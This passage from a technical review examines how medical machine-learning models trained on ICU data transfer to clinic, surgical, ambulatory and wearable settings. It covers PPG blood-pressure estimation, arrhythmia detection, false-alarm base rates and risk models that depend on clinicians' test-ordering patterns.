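| By window | Patients and stretches of the same signal | 8.01 |

Guessing the same pressure every time gives errors whose standard deviation equals that of the pressures themselves, which is 21 to 23 mmHg in the MIMIC datasets. PPG2ABP was therefore no better than a constant guess on patients outside its training data, and nearly all its apparent accuracy came from leakage.

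Leakage is hard to rule out in older work. Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, call it unavoidable in the UCI set because patient identifiers are missing. They also describe a study whose authors shuffled 150,000 samples from all their subjects before splitting them. Potail and colleagues report that when González and colleagues kept training and test subjects separate on several public datasets, most models did only modestly better than always predicting the training-set mean, and some did no better.

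Researchers can also lower the error by removing difficult cases. Mehta and colleagues trained their own network on MIMIC with systolic pressures from 65 to 200 mmHg, and its errors had a standard deviation of 15.8 mmHg. This fell to 14.0 mmHg when they restricted the range to 75–165 mmHg, and to 12.4 mmHg when they restricted it to 75–150 mmHg. They also tried discarding the less regular PPG signals, and the strictest filter improved performance by 29.7% but removed 63% of the data. A wearable device has to work at whatever pressures its users have, and with signals that will often be irregular.

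Short recordings make personal calibration look better than it is. As a check, the team used the average of the first three reference pressures in each MIMIC recording as a fixed prediction for that recording. The errors had a standard deviation of 8.61 mmHg, compared with 9.82 mmHg for their network after correction with a single reference reading. Blood pressure usually changes little during a six-minute recording, so a good score on this test is not evidence that a device can track changes.

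### Support vector models in the ICU and the clinic

Weber-Boisvert and colleagues compared ICU patients in the UCI set with seated clinic patients in PPG-BP. They described each pulse with 31 features, such as its width at several heights, the time between landmarks, and its slopes and curvature. After they removed faulty signals, 21,698 segments remained in the UCI set and 211 people remained in PPG-BP.

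Of the 31 features, 22 had significantly different distributions in the two datasets. Heart rate explained little of this, since 20 or 21 features still differed after adjusting for it (the paper gives both numbers). ICU pulses tended to be narrower and more pointed. Systolic pressures were similar in the two groups, but average diastolic pressure was lower in the ICU data (64.3 vs 71.8 mmHg).

More important for a model is how each feature relates to pressure. The team used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when higher values of one quantity do not go with consistently higher or lower values of the other. These are some of the correlations with systolic pressure:

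| Pulse feature | PPG-BP (clinic) | UCI (ICU) |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the late systolic wave relative to the early one | 0.50 | 0.09 at most |
| Ageing index, computed from the pulse's curvature | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Width near the top of the pulse | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Slope from the peak to the dicrotic notch | −0.23 | 0.11 |
| Curvature near the peak (the ratio c/a) | −0.28 | 0.24 |

Eight features had correlations with blood pressure stronger than 0.40 in the clinic patients of PPG-BP but weaker than 0.10 in the ICU patients of the UCI set. The c/a ratio had the strongest correlation in the UCI set, 0.24, but its correlation in PPG-BP had the opposite sign. A model that learned from the UCI set to predict higher pressure from a higher c/a ratio would therefore be wrong, on average, about the PPG-BP patients.

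To see what this does to predictions, the team trained a support vector regression model on each dataset. This older method, which is not a deep network, estimates pressure by adding up contributions from training examples, with the largest contributions from the examples most similar to the new pulse. Because very high and very low pressures were rare, the team gave them extra weight in both training and scoring. The main score was R²:

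R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the model) / (weighted squared error of predicting the weighted mean)

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value is worse than that. The results for systolic pressure were:

| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Correlation of prediction with reference | MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG-BP | PPG-BP | 0.63 | 0.63 | 13.96 |
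| PPG-BP | UCI | −0.07 | 0.09 | 21.03 |
| UCI | UCI | 0.31 | 0.42 | 16.66 |
| UCI | PPG-BP | 0.12 | 0.45 | 16.68 |

When a model was moved from the ICU to the clinic, the direction that matters for outpatients and wearables, R² fell from 0.31 to 0.12, but the correlation rose slightly and the MAE barely changed. When a model was moved from the clinic to the ICU, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.09. Weber-Boisvert and colleagues describe "a practically complete loss of predictive power" for all models, but that description fits only the move from the clinic to the ICU.

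These scores are compatible because the ICU-trained model kept its predictions close to the average. The predictions had a standard deviation of only 5.74 mmHg, compared with about 20 mmHg for the PPG-BP participants' actual pressures. The model ranked the clinic patients about as well as the ICU records, but it greatly underestimated the differences between their pressures. This lowers R² sharply because the team gave extra weight to extreme pressures. Increasing the spread of the predictions would help only a little, since a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to at most about 20% of the unweighted variance.

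The ICU-trained model had an MAE of 16.7 mmHg in both the UCI set and PPG-BP. If the MAE counts every sample equally, a constant guess would give about 17 mmHg in the UCI set and 16 mmHg in PPG-BP. The model was therefore about as accurate as a constant guess even on ICU data, so it had little accuracy to lose outside the ICU.

The scores within each dataset may be too high as well. For PPG-BP, the team chose the features and settings that performed best on the same 211 people used to calculate the final score. For the UCI set, they kept one sample per "subject", which gave 7,087 samples, but the set has no patient identifiers, so they must have treated each recording as a separate person. Some patients probably appeared in both the training and test data. Both problems would exaggerate the drop in performance when a model is tested on a different dataset.

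### Five networks trained on hospital data

The benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues asks the same question of deep networks that work on the raw waveform. They compared five:

- **LeNet1D**, a small convolutional network.
- **XResNet1d50 and XResNet1d101**, much deeper convolutional networks with connections that let a signal skip layers, which makes them easier to train.
- **Inception1D**, which applies short and long filters side by side.
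- **S4**, a state space model, which updates a running summary as it moves along the signal.

The team trained them on the MIMIC part of PulseDB, the VitalDB part, and both together. For each source they used three designs. The test set held either other segments from the training patients, new patients, or new patients with a larger share of extreme pressures. No architecture was best throughout. These are the systolic errors of XResNet1d101, which the team chose for its later experiments, on the first two designs:

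| Training and test source | MAE, same patients (mmHg) | MAE, new patients (mmHg) | Constant guess, new patients (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 9.52 | 15.47 | 17.69 |
| VitalDB | 9.09 | 12.70 | 14.88 |
| Both | 9.43 | 13.97 | 16.48 |

The constant guess here is the median pressure, and its error comes from the team's own measurements. The network's error was only 2.2 to 2.5 mmHg lower than the guess's error on new patients, compared with roughly 6 to 9 mmHg lower on patients it had been trained on.

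The small LeNet1D helps explain the gap. With both sources combined, its error on new patients was 13.88 mmHg, slightly lower than that of the far larger XResNet1d101. On familiar patients, its error was 14.66 mmHg, more than 5 mmHg higher than the larger network's. XResNet1d101 seems to have used its extra capacity mostly to memorise individual patients, as Moulaeifard and colleagues also suspect.

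They then trained networks on one half of PulseDB and tested them on the other. A network trained on MIMIC had an error of 14.87 mmHg on new VitalDB patients, against 14.88 for the constant guess. Moving from an ICU in Boston to operating rooms in Seoul was therefore enough to remove almost all of the network's advantage. A network trained on VitalDB did worse than the constant guess on MIMIC patients, with an error of 20.29 mmHg against 17.69. All these patients were in hospital, most with finger clips and all with arterial lines.

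### The same networks on outside data

The team also tested the networks on four outside datasets: Sensors (another extract of MIMIC-III), the UCI set, PPG-BP and BCG. The table gives systolic errors for the networks developed with separate patients for training and testing. The error of the constant guess is taken as 0.8 times the standard deviation of systolic pressure in each dataset.

| Test set | Constant guess (mmHg) | VitalDB-trained (mmHg) | MIMIC-trained (mmHg) |
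|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 17.4 | 18.45 | 35.66 |
| UCI | 17.1 | 25.05 | 40.60 |
| PPG-BP | 16.4 | 18.69 | 35.66 |
| BCG | 12.2 | 10.05 | 17.14 |

(For the UCI set, the constant guess uses the standard deviation of 21.4 mmHg from Weber-Boisvert and colleagues. Moulaeifard and colleagues print 11.16, which looks like a misprint.)

The VitalDB-trained network did much better than the MIMIC-trained one on every outside dataset, but it beat the constant guess only on BCG. Across all nine training subsets, the team reports 36 systolic results on outside data for networks trained in the ordinary way. Only one other result beat a constant guess, an error of 16.27 mmHg on Sensors from a different VitalDB-trained network. Several more, mostly on BCG, did so after reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples whose pressures are more common in the target dataset. The range of 10.0 to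 18.6 mmHg that the paper's abstract gives for outside data covers roughly the best result on each dataset except UCI, where the best error was 19.70 mmHg.

The VitalDB-trained network had a lower MAE on BCG's mostly healthy participants (10.05 mmHg) than on new surgical patients (12.70 mmHg), but this doesn't mean that it works better on healthy people. The BCG participants' pressures vary less, so the error of the constant guess also fell, from 14.88 to about 12.2 mmHg. The network's error was 15% below the constant guess on the surgical patients and about 18% below it on BCG, which is a good result for transfer because the network kept its small advantage.

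The result is also fragile. The 3,063 BCG segments come from only 40 people, and 10.05 mmHg is the best of the nine results on them without reweighting. The other eight range from 13.36 to 26.95 mmHg, all worse than a constant guess. A test on another group of healthy people is needed to show whether this training subset is really better or was partly lucky.

The MIMIC-trained network's error on BCG is 17.14 mmHg, about 40% higher than that of the constant guess. A wrong average does not explain the excess error, because predicting the MIMIC patients' average of 123 mmHg for every healthy participant, without using their pulses, would give an error of about 12.3 mmHg.

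For diastolic pressure, however, the same MIMIC-trained network had an error of 5.90 mmHg on BCG, the lowest of all nine and below the 7.4 mmHg of a constant guess. The VitalDB-trained network had an error of 6.93 mmHg. A network can therefore learn something from ICU data that holds for healthy people, even though this one's systolic estimates were poor.

### Is illness the reason?

The difference in health between ICU patients and healthy people does not explain the MIMIC-trained network's errors well. The network had an error of 15.47 mmHg on new MIMIC patients from PulseDB, but 35.66 mmHg on Sensors and 40.60 mmHg on the UCI set, which also consist of MIMIC patients. Its lowest error on an outside dataset was on the healthy group.

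Something other than illness must separate PulseDB's MIMIC recordings from the other two extracts, and signal processing is a likely candidate. The outside datasets came from another benchmark with its own processing, and their segments last 5 seconds or less instead of 10. A network that depended on some detail of how PulseDB selected or filtered the MIMIC signals would fail on any other version of them. Since PPG-BP and BCG also came from that other benchmark, the errors on those sets combine the effects of a new population and new processing.

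It is unclear why the networks trained on VitalDB lost less accuracy. The two training subsets are similar in size and both contain 360 segments per patient, so the quantity of data does not explain the difference. Surgical patients may be closer to the general population than ICU patients are, or VitalDB's signals may be more uniform. Adding the MIMIC patients to VitalDB made the training set larger and more varied, but increased the error on three of the four outside datasets. Errors also tended to be larger when blood pressures in the test dataset were distributed differently from those in the training dataset.

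Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on MIMIC as the field's main training dataset. A later paper, *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), cites their finding and appears to train on the same VitalDB subset. It tests whether a network's estimates of its own uncertainty remain reliable on the same outside data.

### Blood pressure in daily life

The participants in all four outside datasets were lying or sitting still. The Aurora-BP dataset is closer to how people use a smartwatch. Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues recruited 1,125 people aged 21 to 85 for it, as they describe in *A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement*. The wearable devices recorded PPG, ECG, movement and tonometry, which senses the pulse by pressing on the artery at the wrist.

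Tonometry gave better results than PPG. Its systolic errors had a standard deviation of 9.8 mmHg in the laboratory and 8.7 mmHg for 24-hour averages, which are easier to estimate than single readings because random errors partly cancel out. Counting only readings taken in the posture used for calibration reduced the standard deviation by a further 15 to 20%.

The errors were smaller in younger people, with a standard deviation of 7.8 mmHg in the laboratory, and in people with normal blood pressure, at 8.1 mmHg. Microsoft's *Aurora* project page warns that developers had mostly tested earlier cuffless devices on small groups of young, healthy people, which makes a device look better than it would in general use. Some of the difference in error between groups would appear with any method, since blood pressure necessarily varies less among people selected for normal pressure. A healthy test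 group therefore suits a device meant for healthy people, but only if researchers compare the device's error with that of a constant guess in the same group.

Of the participants, 483 also wore the devices during ordinary life. According to *Hypertension screening via awake–sleep differences in photoplethysmogram signals*, the equipment recorded 15 seconds of PPG at the left wrist and took one cuff reading on the right arm every half hour by day and every hour at night. The wrist and the cuff may be at different heights, so even a perfect wrist measurement would not always match the cuff reading.

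In *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained boosted decision trees on these recordings, using seven inputs that included heart rate, arm angle and the time the pulse takes to reach the wrist. The average error in systolic pressure was 14.32 mmHg by day and 14.22 mmHg at night. Systolic pressure in the group had a standard deviation of 20.04 mmHg, so guessing the group's mean every time would give an average error of about 16 mmHg.

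This model's training data included no ICU patients, since it came from the same study as the test data. Yet the model beat a constant guess by less than 2 mmHg, slightly below the 2.2 to 2.5 mmHg margin that XResNet1d101 achieved on new hospital patients. The comparison is rough, because seven summary features carry less information than a full waveform and movement degrades the signal. Still, training on ambulatory patients instead of ICU patients would probably not be enough to make a PPG-based device accurate. Because the errors are large, Shen and colleagues give a range of plausible pressures with each estimate.

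### Following one person over time

A wearable device would be most useful for tracking changes in its owner's blood pressure. Most of the scores above do not measure this, because they mix differences between people with changes within each person. Heimark, Bøtker-Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit*, separated the two while testing generalisation in the opposite direction, from the general population to the ICU.

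Their device was a chest belt with ECG and PPG sensors. It measured pulse arrival time, the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the pulse reaching the PPG sensor, which usually shortens as pressure rises. The team had derived a simple formula linking this delay and heart rate to blood pressure, using data from members of the general population, who tensed their muscles to raise their pressure. They then applied it to 25 ICU patients with arterial lines, after calibrating it to each patient with three minutes of reference readings.

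The systolic MAE was 7.6 mmHg, lower than any error in the outside tests above. The correlation between estimate and reference was 0.91 with all patients' readings pooled, but only 0.23 within individual patients. The calibration had supplied each patient's usual pressure, which was enough to produce a low error and a high pooled correlation. The formula followed later changes poorly, although the median patient's systolic pressure varied by 29 mmHg during the test.

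The formula did worst when pressure fell while heart rate rose, a dangerous combination in an ICU patient. This is possibly because pulse arrival time includes the short delay before the heart ejects blood. Stress and some drugs shorten that delay, so the pulse arrives earlier and the formula would estimate a higher pressure. Models fitted to the first half of each patient's recording did somewhat better than the formula when tested on the second half, with an MAE of 6.5 mmHg and a within-patient correlation of 0.39. Blood pressure may be easier to track in healthy people than in these patients, but a low error after calibration would not show that it is.

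### Tests published in 2026

Much of the newest work still uses data from hospital patients, even when the models are intended for healthy people. *Personalized and Explainable Blood Pressure Estimation from PPG via Hybrid CNN--Morphological Features* (2026) aims at preventive monitoring and selects people with normal blood pressure, but takes them all from MIMIC-III. Its authors acknowledge that they have not yet verified how the model performs under the movement and noise of daily life.

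*Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) describes its 1,103 subjects as healthy adults, but they also come from MIMIC-III and VitalDB, so they were in intensive care or having surgery at the time. Even in this selected group, the study found existing models too inaccurate for clinical use. Adding age, sex and body mass index to the input markedly improved accuracy, as one would expect if the same pulse wave can correspond to different blood pressures at different ages.

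Lee, Sujanyal and colleagues (2026) collected new recordings from 100 ICU patients in Florida for *Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features*. They kept training and test patients separate and report a systolic MAE of 8.61 mmHg. However, they corrected the model with each patient's first reference reading, and the recordings lasted only ten minutes, so repeating that first reading might have done nearly as well, as the fixed values did in MIMIC.

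Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Signal Representations Methods and Deep Learning Architectures*, trained networks on ICU data from the UCI set and tested them on a separate group of 26 participants, with a cuff as the reference. According to Potail and colleagues, the correlation with the cuff was 0.96 for systolic and 0.74 for diastolic pressure. The systolic figure is far higher than the other evidence would suggest, and close to the limit of what a cuff can confirm. If the cuff's random errors had a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and the group's cuff readings had a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, even a perfect device would reach a correlation of only about 0.92.

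In a sample of 26 people, a few with very high or very low pressure can produce a strong correlation. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset, so a device that reads 20 mmHg too high for everyone could still have a correlation of 0.96. Zhang and colleagues report the outside results only as correlations, so readers cannot tell whether the model's errors were smaller than those from always guessing the same value.

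## Detecting heart rhythm, heart rate and breathing rate

Heart rate and rhythm are easier to detect in a PPG than blood pressure, which a network can estimate only indirectly from the shape of the pulse. On new people, its blood pressure estimates are often little better than a constant guess. Each heartbeat normally produces one pulse, so a model can find the heart rate by counting pulses. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the gaps between pulses vary without a pattern, whether the arteries are stiff or elastic and whether the sensor is on a finger or a wrist. Breathing has a fainter effect on the signal, mostly slow changes in the height and spacing of the pulses.

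These tasks might therefore transfer from ICU patients to healthy people better than blood pressure does. If this explanation is right, models should do well on rhythms with distinctive pulse timing and badly on rhythms that differ from normal mainly in where the heartbeat starts. Models that use only pulse timing should also lose less accuracy in a new population than models that use the whole waveform.

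### The MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG benchmark

In *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram*, Moulaeifard and colleagues tested two networks from the blood-pressure benchmark on these tasks, the deep XResNet1d101 and the small LeNet1D. They used MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG, which contains 6.4 million 30-second PPG segments from 6,189 ICU patients with a mean age of 64.

One task was to detect AF and atrial flutter, a related arrhythmia. Another was to separate those two from sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm at any speed. The most detailed task had 13 rhythms. For AF, XResNet1d101 reached an AUROC of 0.96 and LeNet1D 0.94. In the detailed task, XResNet1d101 did much better on some rhythms than on others:

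| Rhythm | Typical pulse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus tachycardia | Fast and regular | 0.97 |
| Sinus bradycardia | Slow and regular | 0.96 |
| Atrial fibrillation | Irregular | 0.96 |
| Ventricular pacing | Regular, started by a pacemaker | 0.79 |
| Atrial flutter | Often regular | 0.78 |
| Junctional rhythm | Regular, started between the upper and lower chambers | 0.62 |

This pattern fits the explanation, although it may partly reflect a shortage of examples. AF occurred in 1,132 patients, but flutter in only 210 and junctional rhythm in 78. LeNet1D scored 0.83 on junctional rhythm, so 0.62 is not a firm limit on what a PPG can reveal.

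AF was harder to detect at slow heart rates. The AUROC was 0.97 above 100 beats a minute and 0.88 below 60, possibly because at slow rates each segment contains fewer intervals between beats for the network to compare. This could matter in healthy people, many of whom have a resting rate near 60.

For heart rate and breathing rate, the useful comparison is again with a constant guess, here the median. Systolic pressure is included for contrast:

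| Quantity | MAE of constant guess | MAE of XResNet1d101 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 14.37 | 1.13 | 92% |
| Breathing rate (breaths a minute) | 5.34 | 2.97 | 44% |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 19.06 | 16.13 | 15% |

The order is to be expected if accuracy depends on how directly the answer appears in the signal. Breathing estimates were still rough. Their 95% limits of agreement were about 10 breaths a minute either side of the reference, while the middle half of the reference values ran only from 15.7 to 24.8. The team's filter may have contributed, because it weakened waves slower than 30 a minute. This removes much of the baseline movement that breathing causes and leaves the network to rely on the pulses themselves.

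Moulaeifard and colleagues tested heart rate and breathing rate estimation only on ICU patients. Heart rate estimation seems likely to work on a healthy person sitting still, since the network is essentially counting pulses. Breathing rate is more doubtful, because a ventilator changes the pulse differently from natural breathing. Breathing rate also varies less among healthy adults. If their resting rates were spread evenly between 12 and 20 breaths a minute, guessing 16 for everyone would give an MAE of 2, so a network with an MAE of 2.97 would be less accurate than that guess.

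### An outside test on arrhythmia patients

For an outside test of the rhythm networks, the team used recordings from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing. The network did as well on AF there as in the ICU, but its results on some other rhythms were worse:

| Task | Rhythm | AUROC, ICU patients | AUROC, Beijing patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF detection | AF | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sinus or atrial arrhythmia | Sinus rhythm | 0.92 | 0.89 |
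| Sinus or atrial arrhythmia | AF or flutter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 13 rhythms | Sinus rhythm | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 13 rhythms | Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 13 rhythms | Ventricular tachycardia | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest that differences in labelling explain part of the drop in performance for sinus rhythm. In the detailed task, their network treats fast, slow and irregular sinus rhythm as separate classes, while the Beijing data have a single sinus rhythm class. A fast sinus rhythm that the network classifies correctly can therefore count as a miss.

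The sampling rate is another possible cause. The network was trained on signals with 125 samples a second, but the Beijing segments had 100 (1,000 samples over ten seconds). Unless the team corrected for this, a pulse of 80 beats a minute would have appeared as 100, the threshold for tachycardia. The error would do little harm to AF detection, because an irregular pulse stays irregular when time is compressed.

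Supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers, is often regular. Only 193 of the ICU patients had it, and the team expects more training data to help.

For the Beijing dataset, described in *Multiclass Arrhythmia Detection and Classification From Photoplethysmography Signals*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) recorded 228 patients during catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an arrhythmia. The dataset contains no healthy people, but the patients' mean age was 52 and the team excluded anyone with severe structural heart disease, so they were probably much less ill than ICU patients. They lay on their backs with a fingertip sensor, and the team discarded 19% of the segments because the PPG or ECG was poor. The AF result is therefore good evidence of transfer to another hospital, country and kind of patient,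 but weak evidence about healthy people wearing watches.

The test was also smaller and easier than a test on the full dataset would have been. Liu and colleagues released only their validation and test data, which come from 91 patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues then left out every segment labelled as containing premature beats, extra heartbeats that arrive early and make the pulse uneven. Such segments are among the hardest to tell from AF. Liu and colleagues' network misclassified 21.5% of segments with premature atrial beats as AF.

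### An ICU-trained detector at the wrist

*Learning From Alarms* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests the move to wearables more directly. The team trained a convolutional network on 8.5 million PPG segments from 24,100 ICU patients in San Francisco. The labels came from bedside-monitor alarms, which rely on automatic ECG analysis and are often wrong. To limit the effect of wrong labels, the team first sorted the signals into six groups by shape, without using the labels. They then added a training objective that favoured similar internal representations for signals in the same group.

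They tested the finished network on data from three other institutions:

| Test data | Sensor and setting | Share of good signals | AUROC, all signals | AUROC, good signals | AUROC, poor signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Fingertip, hospital | 58.5% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Emory | Wrist, hospital | 20.1% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Stanford | Wrist, ambulatory | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

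On good signals, the ICU-trained network worked at least as well at the wrist as at the fingertip. The large drop in performance on the Stanford data came from poor signals, which make up four-fifths of that set. This supports the idea that an irregular pulse means much the same in different people, as long as the sensor records it properly.

Ordinary training on hospital data, without the grouping step, gave an AUROC of 0.92 in Los Angeles but only 0.59 at Stanford. The grouping step therefore added about 0.01 in Los Angeles and 0.15 at Stanford. A developer who tested only on other hospital patients would hardly have noticed the benefit.

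The Stanford participants are not a healthy population either. Torres-Soto and Ashley (2020), in *Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices*, list 107 people having a cardioversion (a treatment that restores normal rhythm), 41 having an exercise stress test and 15 wearing a device in daily life. Ding and colleagues describe the stress-test group as healthy, with a mean age of 56. None of that group had AF, so mistaking exercise for AF would lower the network's score.

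Some of the labels may also be wrong. Han, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Multiclass arrhythmia classification using multimodal smartwatch photoplethysmography signals collected in real-life settings*, cite a re-examination of the Stanford detector. The detector's sensitivity was 0.98 on the dataset's test portion but 0.59 on the portions used for training and validation, and Han and colleagues take this as a sign of bad labels. Mislabelling could partly explain the low AUROC on poor signals, though the AUROC of 0.97 on good signals suggests that their labels are mostly correct.

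### Smartwatch models applied to ICU patients

Han and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained on data from Pulsewatch, a clinical trial in which stroke survivors aged 50 or over wore a smartwatch and an ECG patch for two weeks of ordinary life, and from a companion study of people with known AF. The two studies supplied 166,904 segments from 106 people. The researchers kept only segments with movement noise in at most five of every 30 seconds.

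The models sorted segments into normal rhythm, AF and premature beats. Some received the PPG waveform. Others received only the heart rate, calculated from the gaps between pulses and supplied both on a fixed scale and on one stretched to show small changes. The team then applied the models, without retraining, to patients wearing a different model of watch in a clinic and to 13 MIMIC-III patients with fingertip sensors. The score is the average of the AUROCs for the three classes:

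| Model | Pulsewatch | Other watch | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, heart rate only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Larger network, waveform, heart rate and movement | 0.98 | Below 0.94 | 0.87 |

The larger network did better on the data it was developed on but worse on all other data. The heart-rate model also performed best on MIMIC-III, ahead of the team's small network with waveform and movement added. This is what we would expect if the timing explanation is correct.

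However, MIMIC-III has no movement sensor, so the team gave the models a constant value in its place. This put models that had learned to use movement at a disadvantage unrelated to the waveform. The test also included only thirteen patients, with five or six contributing to each class. The result favours pulse timing as an input, but a larger test comparing heart rate with the waveform alone would be more convincing.

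### Why most alarms can be false in healthy people

An AF detector can keep its AUROC in a new population and still become much less useful, because AF is rarer there. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence:

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

An AF detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.95 would raise 1,840 true alarms and 400 false ones among 10,000 ICU patients, 2,000 of whom have AF, so 82% of its alarms would be true. Among 10,000 people from the general population, 100 of whom have AF, it would raise 92 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% would be true. The share of true alarms falls only because AF is less common in the second group, which is a simple example of label shift.

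| Group | Prevalence of AF | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| ICU patients | 20% (18% in MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG) | 82% |
| People over 65 | 9% | 65% |
| General population | 1% | 16% |

Outside the ICU, Ding and colleagues give a prevalence of 1–2% for the general population. At 1%, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 needs a specificity of about 0.991 for half its alarms to be true.

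The benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues reports a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.98, but at different alarm thresholds. Sensitivity is 0.92 when specificity is allowed to fall to about 0.80, and specificity is 0.98 when sensitivity is allowed to fall to about 0.80. At 1% prevalence, about 4% of alarms would be true at the first threshold and 29% at the second.

The calculation above assumes one test per person, but a watch tests repeatedly throughout the day. If a detector with a specificity of 0.95 checked one segment an hour for 24 hours and its errors were independent, 71% of people without AF would get at least one false alarm that day. Requiring several positive segments in a row reduces false alarms, but less so when one cause, such as a loose strap, affects all the segments.

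AF also comes and goes. *A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals* (Fattahi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stroke patients with confirmed AF who were in AF for 2%, 6% and 15% of roughly 680 hours each. The proportion of segments with AF in a general population is therefore lower than the proportion of people who have it. By contrast, 15% to 41% of segments in the test sets of Ding and colleagues showed AF.

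### Movement and extra beats

The base-rate calculation uses a fixed specificity, but movement and premature beats can lower it. Premature beats are common and usually harmless in people with healthy hearts.

Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, measured the effect of movement on two detectors trained on wrist recordings from 34 cardiac-rehabilitation patients. One detector used the PPG waveform and the other used measures of how irregular the pulse was. The team generated artificial 25-second PPGs from real sequences of heartbeats and added disturbances modelled on real ones. With a disturbance lasting 12 seconds, the results were:

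| Disturbance | Waveform detector, sensitivity / specificity | Timing detector, sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Poor skin contact | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| Hand movement | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Forearm movement | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Sensor shifting on the skin | 0.40 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

Noise limits the advantage of pulse timing. A timing detector must first find the pulses, and noise can hide real ones or create false ones, making a regular rhythm look irregular. With poor skin contact, the share of people without AF whom the timing detector wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 27%. If 1% of people had AF, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 14% to 3%. Movement also made both detectors miss AF, which was the larger problem for the waveform detector.

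Frequent premature beats can raise the overall false-alarm rate substantially even if few people have them. Suppose a detector gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary segments without AF and on 21.5% of those with frequent premature beats, the rate Liu and colleagues found for premature atrial beats. If 5% of segments have frequent premature beats, the overall false-alarm rate doubles to about 2%. Leaving these segments out of a test, as the Beijing test did, would hide the increase. In the Pulsewatch trial, premature beats affected 11.6% of usable segments, although all the participants had previously had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

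An accelerometer can help distinguish movement from arrhythmia. When Han and colleagues added accelerometer data to their models' inputs, sensitivity rose by an average of 4 percentage points for AF and 6 for premature beats. MIMIC-III has no accelerometer recordings, so a model trained only on it cannot learn to use them.

Fattahi and colleagues tried a second check that needs no new sensor. When a hospital-trained detector raised an alarm, they made several slightly altered copies of the signal and averaged the detector's outputs across them. They assumed that small changes to the signal would affect the output less for real AF than for noise. They tested this on about 4,500 hours of PPG from 17 public datasets of people unlikely to have AF. The average false-positive rate fell by up to 4.4% for a large pre-trained model and 1.3% for a conventional network.

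Ignoring poor signals is probably more effective. Torres-Soto and Ashley trained their detector to assess signal quality as well as rhythm, and scored it only on excellent segments. In 11 people without AF who wore the device in daily life, fewer than 0.7% of these segments gave false alarms. With the detector's reported sensitivity of 0.98, about 59% of alarms would be true at 1% prevalence. However, the detector cannot find an episode of AF that begins and ends while the wearer is moving.

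## Risk and infection models used outside intensive care

A heart-rhythm detector needs only the pulse, but models that predict whether a patient will deteriorate, die or develop sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) usually work from the patient record. The record holds vital signs, laboratory results and evidence of what the staff did. Staff chose when to take each blood sample and may have started a drug afterwards. These decisions partly reflect how worried they were, so a model can use them to predict the outcome. Outside hospital, there are usually no staff to make these decisions.

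### Tests as a sign of concern

Sicker patients have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, grouped by the general health class that doctors assigned them. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many.

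*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day when a test is ordered also predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, and a sample taken late in the evening is more likely to come from someone who has just got worse. The review also describes a daily pattern in ICU patients' glucose that arose at least partly because staff sampled sicker patients more often, although researchers first took it for a biological rhythm.

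*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that BEACON, an ICU model that gives alarms for circulatory failure, relied partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. An earlier offline check, which simulated evenly spaced measurements, had found only a minor effect. The alarms may also have prompted more testing, since lactate testing rose from 60% in randomly chosen comparison periods to 74% in the four hours after an alarm. An alarm could therefore lead to tests that the model then uses as a sign of concern.

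### What happens to the cue at home

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients will become seriously ill within a day. Staff order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 because something looks wrong, and for 180 of the other 900. The table compares this hospital with two groups of 1,000 people at home. The share who fall ill is kept at 10% in all three groups so that only test ordering differs.

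| Setting | Ill among people with a test | Ill among people without a test |
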